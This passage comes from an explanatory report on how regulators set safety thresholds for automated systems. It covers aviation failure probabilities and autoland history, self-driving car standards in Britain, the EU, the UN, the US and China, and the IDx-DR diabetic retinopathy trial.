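| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
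| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The permitted probability falls by a factor of 100 with each step up in severity from minor. These limits are approximate, and the FAA may accept a calculated probability of up to three times the limit in the two most severe classes.

Besides meeting the numerical limit, a design must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers must therefore assume that any one part will fail in flight and show that the aircraft survives. The FAA also rejects a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen. A catastrophic failure condition must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to occur in the entire working life of all aircraft of that type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million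 hours, a condition exactly at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour has about a 6% chance of occurring at least once.

### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the figure in the 1960s and 1970s, starting with the certification of Concorde. The FAA's account has three steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The regulators required the systems of the new aircraft to do better than that in total.
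3. Adding up the probability of every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The 10% was a rough estimate, and the figure of 100 conditions was an assumption. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, all at the limit, would reach three times the original allowance. Even with 100, the fleet in the example above could be expected to have six catastrophes over its lifetime, although any one condition would probably never occur.

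The baseline was the accident record of existing aircraft, and pilots' error rate played no part in the calculation. The reasoning resembled the French GAMAB principle, since a new aircraft's systems had to be no more dangerous than those already flying. The number became an absolute target because regulators kept it while the accident record improved. Fatal accidents from all causes now happen about once in ten million flights, or about once in 20 million flight hours if flights average two hours. The 1960s allowance for aircraft systems alone was twice that rate.

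A modern fleet that had failures as often as the values allow would therefore be very dangerous. The FAA warns that the values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". It keeps them because aircraft designed with them, and with the rule against single failures, have proved acceptably safe in service.

The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew errors. In these calculations, engineers may assume that pilots will respond correctly to a warning if it is recognisable and the response doesn't overload the crew. That assumption proved wrong in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

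This makes it harder to replace a pilot's action with a machine's. Suppose that a system misbehaves once in 100,000 flight hours and that the aircraft will then crash unless the pilot or a second machine corrects the problem. If the correction is left to the pilot, engineers can assume in their calculation that it will succeed. If it is left to the machine, they must show that the machine fails on no more than one in 10,000 of those occasions. A pilot who failed once in 1,000 would fail ten times as often as the machine is allowed to, but nobody would have to measure the pilot's failure rate. This double standard exists because engineers can calculate failure rates much more easily for equipment than for people.

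### How accurately a machine must land

Automatic landing is the closest aviation has come to replacing a pilot's skill with a machine. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets limits for it in *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022). These limits apply per landing and again include no comparison with pilots.

| Event | Average probability | Probability with one condition other than wind at its worst |
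|---|---|---|
| Touching down less than 60 m past the start of the runway | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touching down too far along the runway | 1 in a million (beyond 823 m) | 1 in 100,000 (beyond 914 m) |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m wide runway | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Landing hard enough to exceed the structural load limit | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
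| Wing tip, engine or propeller touching the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |

Most of these events are not accidents. An aircraft that lands 50 metres past the start of the runway is still on the runway, and one whose outer wheels are 21 metres from the centreline is still 1.5 metres from the runway's edge. A wing or engine strike is more likely to have serious consequences, so its limit is ten times stricter. The limits in the right-hand column apply to cases such as the least favourable landing weight, so a manufacturer cannot use good averages to hide poor performance in bad conditions. For the worst winds, EASA instead adjusts the average limit according to how common those winds are.

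Showing a rate of one in a million directly would take about three million landings without a miss. EASA instead accepts a computer simulation that varies the wind, the aircraft's weight, the radio guidance and other conditions, together with enough real landings to show that the simulation is accurate. Manufacturers have typically made about 100 real landings. If they can't find wind at the limit, EASA may accept four landings in wind of at least 80% of the limit, provided that the system still has margin.

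If touchdown points follow a bell curve centred between the 60-metre and 823-metre limits, the aircraft needs a standard deviation of no more than about 80 metres to miss each limit only once in a million landings. But 100 landings can establish the standard deviation only to within about 14%. If the true figure were 91 metres, the aircraft would land short about 15 times in a million. Real landings may also produce more extreme misses than a bell curve predicts. The simulation can therefore support a figure of one in a million only if it models the causes of bad landings correctly, especially gusts and faulty guidance signals.

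EASA accepts much weaker statistical evidence for head-up display landing systems, which project guidance into the pilot's line of sight while the pilot flies the landing, than for automatic landing systems. If wind affects performance most, the manufacturer can use 80 simulator approaches in limiting winds, and pilots may abandon up to 20% of them. Even 80 successes in a row would rule out only failure rates above about one in 27. The comparison isn't exact, because these are worst-case winds and abandoning a landing is often the safe choice. Still, EASA is relying on the pilot's judgement to cover risks that the maker of an automatic system would have to quantify.

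### What British regulators required in the 1960s

Britain developed automatic landing largely because of its fog. The government's Blind Landing Experimental Unit found early on that its equipment landed aircraft more accurately than pilots did by hand in good visibility. The equipment would have met a standard of matching human pilots if accuracy had been the only test, but reliability remained the obstacle to using it on passenger flights.

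The Air Registration Board, which set British airworthiness standards, required the risk of a fatal accident during an automatic landing to be below one in ten million, according to Lumsden's *Autoland Development for the VC10*. *The necessity for all weather operations*, an article from the period, calls this "a higher level than yet attained", so automatic landings had to be safer than existing ones. The Concorde estimate of one severe accident per million hours gives a rough idea of how much safer. If a flight lasts two hours, that is two accidents per million flights. If half of those happened during landing, the existing risk was about one in a million, and the Board was asking for a tenfold improvement.

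The Board was slow to turn its target into formal rules. Mayes (1968), in *Autolanding and Safety*, reports that the requirements were still technical notes and working drafts, because the Board didn't want to devise arbitrary regulations for something so new.

Manufacturers tried to meet the target by installing more than one autopilot. If an aircraft had only one, and any failure in the last minute before touchdown were fatal, that autopilot could fail only once in ten million minutes, or about 19 years of continuous running. With two independent autopilots and a perfect switch between them, each could fail once in about 53 hours, and the chance of losing both in the same minute would still be one in ten million. The Vickers VC10 airliner had two autopilots with monitoring equipment. The Hawker Siddeley Trident eventually had three channels, so that two could outvote a faulty one.

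In practice the VC10's two autopilots were less independent than this calculation assumes. Lumsden writes that when the first disconnected, the second was often slightly out of step, and the jolt of switching over made it disconnect too. The monitors also disconnected autopilots that were working properly. Engineers never got the disconnection rate low enough for landings in the poorest visibility, and British Airways removed the equipment after deciding in 1973 that the programme wasn't viable. The airline's VC10 routes also rarely needed it.

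Some observers thought the industry was too cautious. In *Fog Landings for Airliners* (1963), Stewart argued that airlines should "steel themselves" to face the remaining risk, and knew of no serious accident in hundreds of thousands of experimental fog landings. Even 300,000 landings without an accident could show only that the risk was below one in 100,000, a hundred times the Board's limit. The official British count was much lower. The aviation minister told Parliament that the experimental unit's system had made just over 10,000 safe landings (Hansard, 1962).

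Regulators closed part of this gap by approving automatic landing in stages. *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), a notice in an engineering journal, reports that a Trident carrying 80 passengers to Heathrow made the first automatic flare in scheduled service on 10 June 1965. The flare is the last part of the descent, when the aircraft raises its nose to touch down gently. Airlines then used automatic landing in good visibility, when a pilot could see the runway and take over. *Blind Faith* (Ferrier, 2024) describes how international categories divided this progression into steps. In Category I, the pilot must see the runway by 200 feet above the ground. Each later category lowers that height or the required visibility until, in Category IIIC, the pilot need not see the runway.

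The requirements also changed with experience. For many years, regulators generally accepted that landing with less than 400 metres of visibility required a system that could keep working after a failure. Brown and Gurney, of Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, reported worldwide interest in simpler autopilots that would disconnect safely after a failure and leave the pilot to take over. They attributed this interest to advances in avionics, a better understanding of fog and airlines' experience.

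A target for fatal accidents could also miss damage that builds up slowly. Ferrier writes that aircraft sometimes touched down hard in early automatic landings, and that inspectors in the 1970s found fatigue cracks in some Trident wings. The airline scrapped the affected aircraft.

### Why machine learning does not fit

The probability scale works best for parts that break. A pump or sensor wears out at a rate engineers can estimate from past failures. A software mistake is present in every copy from the first flight and causes a problem whenever the circumstances that trigger it arise. The FAA therefore restricts its numbers to hazards that are "statistically controllable" and handles design mistakes through development assurance. Engineers write down what the system must do, check that those requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The checks get stricter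 as the possible consequences get worse, but they don't produce a failure probability for the software.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use a neural network to find the runway in camera images. Nobody can fully describe how a runway looks in every kind of light and weather. Training sets the network's behaviour by adjusting millions of numerical weights, and an engineer can't trace a particular weight to a requirement. The network might work exactly as built and still fail to recognise a wet runway at dusk.

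Engineers can measure how often the network is wrong on test images, but that figure applies to real flights only if the images resemble what the cameras will see. Adding a second network may not help much. Two networks trained on the same images could easily miss the same runway, and the FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent.

European proposals extend development assurance to the training of machine-learning models. EASA's 2024 concept paper calls this "learning assurance". A developer would define the conditions in which the system may operate, show that the training and test data represent them, and measure how well the system performs on new data. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on formal provisions based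 on this work. The industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, initially for models that finish learning before installation.

These methods give regulators better reasons to trust a network, but a test score still doesn't prove that it will fail no more than once in a billion hours. One way to keep the existing limits is to pair the network with a simpler monitor. If the network misplaced the runway once in 10,000 landings and the monitor missed one in 1,000 of those mistakes, an error would go undetected once in ten million landings. The monitor would need some other way to check the aircraft's position, such as radio guidance, and would have to avoid the false alarms that troubled the VC10.

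The FAA doesn't set a failure probability for some evacuation equipment, because aircraft emergencies vary too much for it to define the scenarios needed to calculate one. It requires particular design features or specific reliability tests instead. Regulators could treat some uses of machine learning the same way. However, a neural network that guides landings could cause an accident, while evacuation equipment matters only after something else has gone wrong.

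### Flying with one pilot

When manufacturers proposed taking a pilot out of the airliner cockpit, EASA commissioned a study of two arrangements. In the first, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, and in the second, a single pilot would handle the whole flight. EASA used a parity standard, under which either arrangement would have to be as safe as today's operations with two pilots at the controls.

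The researchers concluded in 2025 that they could not sufficiently demonstrate equivalent safety with current cockpits, even for the cruise-only arrangement. A lone pilot might fall ill or become drowsy with nobody there to notice, and a resting colleague might need time to wake up fully before helping. The lone pilot would also have no second person to catch mistakes.

This is a failure to show non-inferiority, which is weaker than showing that flying with one pilot is more dangerous. A firmer answer requires knowing how many accidents the second pilot prevents. Pilots correct each other constantly, and most of those corrections result in no accident or report. The parity standard favours the existing crew because anyone who wants to remove a pilot has to replace a safety benefit that nobody has fully measured.

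### When there is no able pilot

If the only pilot of a small aircraft collapses, a passenger who has never flown a plane may have to land it unless the aircraft can land itself. Garmin, an American avionics company, sells an emergency landing system that can take over by itself or when someone presses a button. Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot* describes how the system compares runways, distances and weather, and chooses an airport in three-tenths of a second. It can use thousands of airports with standard satellite-guided approaches.

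A system like this can be useful with a much higher failure rate than an airliner's automatic landing system. Suppose a lone pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours. If a backup failed once in 1,000 uses, the risk of the pilot being incapacitated and the backup also failing would be one in a billion per hour. The backup's failure rate per landing would still be 10,000 times the limit the Air Registration Board set in the 1960s. Unwanted activation needs a far stricter limit, because it could take control from a healthy pilot on any flight.

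Using the system also means accepting risks that an airline crew would normally avoid. A commenter in the online discussion *Autoland saves King Air, everyone reported safe* points out that the system lands without information on whether the runway is clear. It broadcasts emergency messages and circles for a few minutes to give people on the ground time to prepare.

The first real use came in December 2025, when a King Air, a twin-engined turboprop, lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system took over and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. The operator said both pilots put on oxygen masks, remained conscious and chose to leave the system in control. The alternative was therefore two trained pilots handling an emergency, a much more demanding comparison than no pilot at all. One success is very little evidence of reliability, since a system that failed 95% of the time would still have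 a 5% chance of succeeding on its first use.

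## Driving: comparison with a good human driver

Aviation regulators set a maximum probability of failure, but most road regulators compare an automated car with a human driver. British law already judged people's driving against that of a competent and careful driver. Driving that falls below this standard is careless, and driving that falls far below it is dangerous. Courts apply the standard to what someone did on a particular occasion, so it doesn't specify a crash rate. Regulators who wanted to apply a human standard to automated cars had to decide how good the human driver should be and how a manufacturer could show that its car was as good.

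### Germany's positive risk balance

In June 2017 an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Under the rules, an automated system can be licensed only if it causes less total harm than human drivers (a positive risk balance). A system that meets this condition can be licensed even if it poses some dangers that engineers cannot eliminate.

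A standard based on all human drivers includes drunk and distracted ones, so it is easier to meet than one based on a good driver. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people on certain roads and automated cars would kill 90, including 30 in crashes that no attentive person would have caused. Automated cars would kill fewer people overall, so a regulator applying only this standard would have no reason to refuse a licence.

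Other rules limit how software may trade one person's safety for another's. The software may not choose victims by age, sex or other personal features, and people who create a traffic risk may not sacrifice people who had no part in it. A regulator could therefore object to a car designed to protect its passengers at the expense of pedestrians, even if total deaths fell.

The commission did not say how much better than people a system must be, or what evidence would prove it. A regulator has to judge the balance before the cars have driven far enough to measure it, so it must rely on a forecast.

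### Three candidates in Britain

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, reviewed automated driving for four years and reported in January 2022. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists the three standards they consulted on.

| Proposed standard | What a regulator would have to establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
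| As safe as a competent and careful driver | How good drivers behave, or how often they crash | Nobody has measured this group's crash rate in Britain |
| As safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident | Who was to blame for each crash | Read literally, a single crash that was the car's fault would breach it |
| Overall, safer than the average driver | Crash rates for the cars and for people | Bad drivers lower the standard |

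All respondents agreed that automated cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use. The commissions recommended that Parliament require the transport secretary to publish a standard.

The commissions were wary of demanding more from a machine than from a person. For example, they did not insist that a car always leave a live traffic lane before stopping when the person in the driving seat fails to take over when asked. Some British motorways have no hard shoulder, so a human driver might not manage it either, and a strict rule could delay a useful technology. They also thought that a car need not cope with a plane landing on the motorway, because society already tolerates such remote risks when people drive.

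The government then proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim resembles the comparison with the average driver.

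Automated cars could match a good human driver and still increase the total number of crashes. Goodall's sober, attentive and cautious drivers crashed about a third less often per mile than drivers as a whole. If automated cars matched that rate but drove 60% more miles than the trips they replaced, because they travelled empty between passengers, total crashes would rise by about 7%.

### Why ministers proposed equivalence

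The Act allows ministers to set a higher standard than that of a careful and competent driver. In a consultation that ran from 17 June to 9 September 2026, they proposed not to do so. This remains a proposal until the government issues a final statement.

The Department for Transport argued that the proposed standard is already higher than average human driving, and that nobody had defined a higher standard in measurable terms. When the department had earlier asked what better-than-careful driving would look like, many answers described ordinary careful driving.

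Its other main concern was delay. The UN was about to adopt the same standard, and a stricter British one would give manufacturers extra work before they could sell cars in Britain. If automated cars are safer than human drivers, each month of delay leads to some avoidable deaths. One respondent also warned that very cautious automated cars might provoke other people to drive aggressively.

The lack of a definition is a weak reason for preferring equivalence, since the department admits that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged either. The argument about delay is stronger, but it depends on how much the stricter standard would delay cars that are already good enough. If a manufacturer's cars crash 80% less often than people, a requirement to be 20% better than a careful driver would add little beyond paperwork. The requirement would mainly exclude weaker systems, and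 the department gave no estimate of how many lives those systems would save.

Some respondents objected to using human drivers as the benchmark at all. In its summary of responses to the earlier call for evidence, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), the department reports concerns that the comparison could lock in an unambitious standard. Critics pointed out that the public expects far more of trains and aircraft than of drivers. Some suggested that regulators should check the quality of a manufacturer's engineering before release and compare crash rates with human ones later, once there was enough data.

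### Turning the standard into ten principles

The department then had to describe the careful and competent driver in terms that an assessor could check before a car went on sale. The draft statement contains ten principles. In shortened form, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control, even when something unexpected happens
3. anticipate, detect and respond to hazards
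4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with other people on the road, especially the most vulnerable
8. respond safely to the emergency services
9. drive itself only within its design limits
10. suit the territory where it operates.

The department chose behaviours partly because people naturally describe good driving that way. Participants in its workshops talked about anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and rarely mentioned crash statistics. Examiners also know how to assess behaviour. Britain's driving test agency and its vehicle approval agency have adapted driving examiners' framework, initially for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method for automated lane-keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as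 a driving examiner.

The department assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. That assumption works fairly well for people, because someone who handles junctions properly for 40 minutes with an examiner can almost certainly recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat. A machine might drive perfectly in the same test and still fail to detect one pedestrian in 100,000. If it met 1,000 pedestrians during its assessment, it would have a 99% chance of finishing without showing the fault. Simulation can search for such faults more efficiently, but only among the situations its designers include.

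Not all ten principles describe behaviour. For example, an assessor cannot see on a test drive whether a car will improve road safety for everyone. The department adds that cars should avoid any "disproportionate increase in risk" for a particular group. A regulator could use that wording to refuse a car that protected its passengers but endangered cyclists, though the wording seems to allow a small increase in risk.

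The last principle comes closest to defining the human baseline. If a manufacturer compares its car with human drivers, its data should come from similar places and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This comparison is demanding, and a manufacturer could not make it from police records alone.

### Why ministers rejected a number

Some people suggested a numerical target instead, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance equal to the safest drivers. The department replied that British trials were too small to show whether a car had met such a target. Collision rates also vary between types of road, official statistics miss some collisions, and problems with data from some police forces make local comparisons unreliable. Crash records also arrive too late to help with the first authorisation.

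These objections are convincing when safety is measured by deaths. Great Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 600 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A trial of 100 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take 120 years to drive that far.

A number for injuries could be useful much sooner. If British cities resembled the American ones where Waymo operates, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes over the 5 million miles that this pilot would cover in a year, and cars with Waymo's record would have three or four. The department's argument is therefore a better reason for leaving a number out of the first authorisation than out of later monitoring. The Act requires the transport secretary to report every year on how the cars perform, but the draft doesn't set a crash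 rate at which the government would withdraw them.

Under the British approach, the transport secretary could refuse a car that brakes late for hazards or misunderstands emergency workers, without waiting for it to hurt anyone. It would be harder to justify refusing a car that performed well in every test but whose manufacturer had a worrying crash record elsewhere. The transport secretary would have to argue that the record showed unsafe driving, because the principles set no limit that the record had exceeded.

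### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. One, a global technical regulation, is for countries such as the United States and China, which write their own vehicle rules. The other, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, including Britain, Japan and EU members. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both cover systems that let a person stop watching the road, even if that person must take over later.

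Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* incorrectly reported that it would take effect in about a month.

The draft that the Department for Transport quoted a week before the vote requires, "as a general concept", safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarised the final edits, which concerned matters such as numbering, fallback procedures and data recording, so the clause appears to have survived unchanged. The words "general concept" make the human driver a guide to the rest of the regulation and leave open how to measure such a driver.

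To win approval, a manufacturer must submit a safety case, which is a set of claims supported by arguments and evidence. It might claim that its car protects pedestrians on unlit roads at least as well as a careful driver would. The argument could be that the car detects people early enough to stop at the speeds it chooses. The evidence would include detection distances from track tests, thousands of simulated crossings, and records of night driving on real roads. An assessor could challenge any part of this, perhaps because the simulated pedestrians all wear light clothing or because the car detects people early enough only on dry roads.

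The manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible, run an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, and monitor and report how its cars perform after release. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) record, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules depend more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests. An approval authority can therefore reject a car because the manufacturer's reasoning is poor, even if the car has passed every test. Two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same documents.

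In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance on comparing automated cars with human drivers. A later version, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers choose their own method if they explained it and accounted for national differences. Manufacturers could compare the car with a reference driver, examine its behaviour, or do both. Authorities would not presume that any method was better.

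The choice of method could change the result. Suppose another car drifts towards the automated car's lane and then cuts in. A manufacturer using a reference driver might model a person who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, and show that its car avoids every collision this person would avoid. An examiner judging the car's behaviour might object that a careful driver would have dropped back when the other car began to drift. A car that waited and then braked extremely fast would pass the manufacturer's test but could fail the examiner's.

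Letting manufacturers choose their method suits a new technology, since a poor official model of a human driver could lead regulators to approve unsafe cars or reject good ones. But it also lets manufacturers pick the comparison that makes their product look best. This matters more under mutual recognition, because an approval from a lenient authority can count in other countries. The question is still open. The wider guidance document went to the world forum's session in November 2026, and the group working on the next phase of the rules has competent and careful driver assessments on its agenda for 7–11 December.

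### The EU's figure of one death in ten million hours

The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles that operate in a predefined area, travel on a fixed route or park themselves. It defines an unreasonable risk as one that is higher overall than the risk from a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology.

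A footnote suggests a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Comparing this with human driving requires converting it to deaths per kilometre. At this rate, a billion hours of operation would result in 100 deaths, so the number of deaths per billion kilometres is 100 divided by the average speed in kilometres per hour.

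| Average speed | Deaths per billion km at the EU figure |
|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 4.0 |
| 40 km/h | 2.5 |
| 50 km/h | 2.0 |
| 100 km/h | 1.0 |

Great Britain has about 3 road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, Germany has roughly 4, and the United States had 7 in 2018. At 50 km/h, the EU's hourly limit works out to about half the German rate. An hourly limit allows more deaths per kilometre the slower a vehicle travels, so a shuttle averaging 25 km/h would be allowed as many per kilometre as German traffic in general, although its low speed ought to make it safer.

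The figure is also hard to enforce. Showing directly that a system meets it would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or about 1.2 billion kilometres at 40 km/h. That is almost three times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. The regulation calls the figure "indicative" and lets manufacturers use other measures if they can show that the result is equally acceptable. A regulator could ask a manufacturer to justify a much weaker target, but could not refuse approval just because the target was different.

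ETSC, a European road safety group, wanted authorities to set the acceptable level themselves. In its comments on the draft regulation, it also asked for serious injuries to count alongside deaths and for the standard to become stricter over time.

The regulation's driving tests give an authority firmer grounds for refusal. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is greater than

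*v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

where *v* is the closing speed, *β* is the braking rate, *ρ* is the delay before braking starts, and *τ* is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a vehicle whose passengers wear seat belts, the regulation uses 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the result is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15, or 1.64 seconds. In its rules on turning, the regulation assumes that human drivers take 1.5 seconds to react. A person that slow would need about 3 seconds in the cut-in test. The automated vehicle must therefore avoid some crashes that a careful human could not avoid by braking, whatever its overall death rate.

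*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* changed the rules for automated parking in March 2026 but kept the death-rate figure. The original scheme capped EU registrations at 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. The amendment prepares for unlimited sales of self-parking vehicles and requires them to avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path. This requirement is realistic in a car park because the vehicle can travel at no more than 30 km/h and can usually just stop.

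### The United States: defects and recalls

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA does not approve a car before it goes on sale. Federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none sets a minimum level of driving skill for software. If an automated car has ordinary controls and meets those standards, a company can sell it without showing that it drives as well as a person.

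NHTSA can act once it finds a safety defect, regardless of how a car's overall crash rate compares with that of human drivers. In 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 robotaxis to correct software that had let cars run into gates, chains and similar barriers, after at least 16 minor collisions, even though its cars were crashing much less often than human drivers at the time. A system that was slightly worse than people at everything, with no pattern that investigators could identify, would be harder to challenge.

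This approach also depends on the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. ETSC, a European group, says in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that the EU has no equivalent central agency and is "driving blind" by comparison.

NHTSA has more say before release when a company wants to remove the steering wheel or pedals, because some federal standards assume that a person will use them. The company then needs an exemption, which normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA's *“Driver-Out” Readiness* describes plans to revise several standards and a faster exemption process announced in June 2025. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) proposed dropping the requirement for a gear display in vehicles without manual controls, because no driver would read it. Such changes remove obstacles for driverless cars but do not test how well they drive.

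In July 2026 NHTSA also began updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists possible chapters, including ones on safety cases and the driving skills an automated system should have. The agency is taking comments until July 2027. Because the guidance is voluntary, ignoring it would not by itself give NHTSA a reason to stop sales.

The United States does not have to adopt the UN standard. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country may adopt all or part of the rules, or give written reasons if it cannot. American law requires federal vehicle standards to be practicable and stated in objective terms. A crash test easily meets those requirements, but "at least as safe as a competent and careful driver" would probably need a defined driver and a repeatable test to meet them.

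States can be stricter about who uses their roads. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering the cars to the public. Its motor vehicle department can refuse or suspend a permit if the cars are unsafe, and it suspended Cruise's permits on those grounds in 2023. A company also needs permission from the state's utilities commission to charge passengers for rides.

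When a driverless car broke a traffic rule in California, police had nobody to ticket. Starting in July 2026, a state law lets officers send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the motor vehicle department, which can look for patterns across the fleet. The notices give the state evidence of dangerous behaviour before someone is hurt, such as a car repeatedly running red lights without hitting anyone, which crash statistics would not show.

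### China: approval for particular roads

Under a national pilot scheme that began in 2023, China reviews each model of automated car before it enters normal service and attaches detailed conditions to its approval, including limits on where the car may drive itself. In December 2025 the authorities approved the first two models that let the driver stop watching the road. A Changan car may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic on certain roads in Chongqing, and an Arcfox car may do so at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing.

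A regulator using this approach can refuse to approve a higher speed or an unfamiliar city without rejecting the car. It also needs to compare the car only with people driving on the approved roads. But a good record in slow traffic on a few expressways would be weak evidence for a wider approval, since the car would have encountered few cyclists, crossings or fast-moving vehicles.

China also supported the UN rules. Its representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that China's national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. The UN text lets manufacturers decide how to compare a car with a careful driver, so China could narrow that freedom by specifying the tests itself.

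## Medicine: trial targets and comparison with clinicians

Medical regulators approve each product for a particular use, much as China approves an automated car for particular roads. They set no general error rate for medical AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks whether a device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks for its intended patients. In the European Union, a manufacturer must show that the risks are acceptable against the benefits, and must justify the level of clinical evidence needed to show this. For most diagnostic software, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's case. The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have "appropriate" accuracy, without giving a number.

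The closest thing to a threshold is the target in a clinical trial. The people running the trial write down in advance what result will count as success, often after discussing it with the regulator. That number applies to one product, one disease and one kind of patient.

### IDx-DR: a test that decides alone

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but doctors can treat the damage if they find it early. IDx-DR analyses photographs of the retina and reports whether a patient has more than mild disease. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it as the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

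*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested diagnostic software on 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary care practices. None had previously been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease the software detects. Staff who had never photographed an eye trained for four hours and then took two pictures of each eye for the software. Certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures and scanned the thickness of the retina. Three expert readers graded the stereoscopic pictures by majority vote without seeing the software's output, and the trial treated their grades as correct. IDx, the company that paid for the trial, had no access to the software or the results until the data were final.

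The experts therefore had better pictures than the software did. An almost identical version of the software had detected 97% of cases in an earlier laboratory test, where it and the experts graded the same pictures.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Published target | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8–91.2% | 88.3–92.7% |

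According to the trial's summary, the software exceeded the published targets, but the statistical test was easier to pass than those targets suggest. The trial only had to rule out a true sensitivity below 75% and a true specificity below 77.5%. The software detected 173 of the 198 patients with the disease. Ruling out a sensitivity below 75% required about 161 detections, and ruling out one below the published target of 85% would have required about 179. The trial therefore showed that sensitivity was probably at least 82%, but not that it was above 85%. Specificity was high enough to rule out a true value below the published target.

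These figures leave out 73 of the 892 patients who completed the trial. Forty of them had no expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, and the confidence interval would still have been above 75%. The software could not use the pictures of the other 33, of whom 10 had the disease. Counting those 10 as missed would lower sensitivity to about 83%, though the product's instructions are for doctors to retest such patients or refer them to an eye specialist. A later study, *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, also found lower sensitivity and specificity when it included patients without usable pictures.

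Eye specialists have often done worse on the same grading scale. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the retina directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, all below even the trial's 75% minimum. The comparison is indirect, because the studies involved different patients, and specialists who missed more cases may also have raised fewer false alarms. The trial did not include a group of ophthalmologists, so it tested the AI against a fixed target rather than against their performance.

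The FDA accepted that the software missed one case in eight. Its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives two main reasons. The disease usually progresses slowly, so a later test can catch a missed case, and patients should still have a yearly eye examination. The trial results support this reasoning, since the software missed only one of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. A false alarm leads only to an examination that the patient should have had anyway.

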